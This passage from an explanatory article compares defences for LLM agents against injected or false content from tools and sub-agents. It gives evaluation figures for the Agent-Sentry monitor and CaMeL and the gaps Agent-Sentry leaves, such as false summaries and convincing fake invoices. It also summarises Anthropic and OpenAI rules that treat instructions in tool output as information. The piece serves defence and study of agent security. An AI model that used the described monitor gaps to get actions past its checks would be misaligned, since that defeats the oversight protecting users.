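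In its headline result, Agent-Sentry allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of successful attacks, but the researchers had fitted its rules to the same runs they tested it on. On runs held back from the fitting, it allowed 87.1% and blocked 93.2%. When they fitted the rules to a separate, larger dataset of their own, it allowed 79.1% and blocked 95.0%. A developer with new kinds of tasks should probably expect it to allow a share of legitimate runs closer to these lower figures.

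In the same comparison, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored only 31.0% on legitimate tasks, and it took about five times as long per run. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between CaMeL and Agent-Sentry, because Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on recordings of completed runs. Agent-Sentry only had to avoid blocking those runs, whereas CaMeL had to carry out the tasks itself.

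Agent-Sentry can't catch a false summary, because there is no action to check until someone relies on it. Sequeira and colleagues say Agent-Sentry also won't reliably stop payment of a fake invoice that looks like a real one. The laptop order would be just as hard to catch, because the user asked for laptops and C is a genuine supplier. Agent-Sentry also relies on the main model to report where each detail came from, although it checks some of those reports against the sources.

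### What developers tell their models about sub-agents

Developers also give their models rules for handling what helpers return. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, a Claude orchestrator acts as the operator or user of its Claude sub-agents, so they should follow its instructions. What the sub-agents send back is "conversational input", a category that also includes documents and search results. Claude should treat any instructions in such input as information, not as orders. If an agent without the authority to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat it only as a report that someone approved.

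The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had a broader rule with a similar effect. They gave tool outputs no authority by default and required the model to treat any instructions in them as information. This would cover a sub-agent's report that arrives as a tool result.

These rules depend on the model following its training, whereas CaMeL enforces a similar separation in software. The rules also deal mainly with who has the authority to instruct the model. A model that follows them perfectly will not treat an instruction in a report as sufficient reason to pay C's deposit, but it may still believe that C charges £28,000.

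The constitution suggests that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Both parts of this guidance can apply to a helper's report, because a dependable helper may be summarising an unreliable page. The main model can apply the guidance only if the report records where each claim came from.
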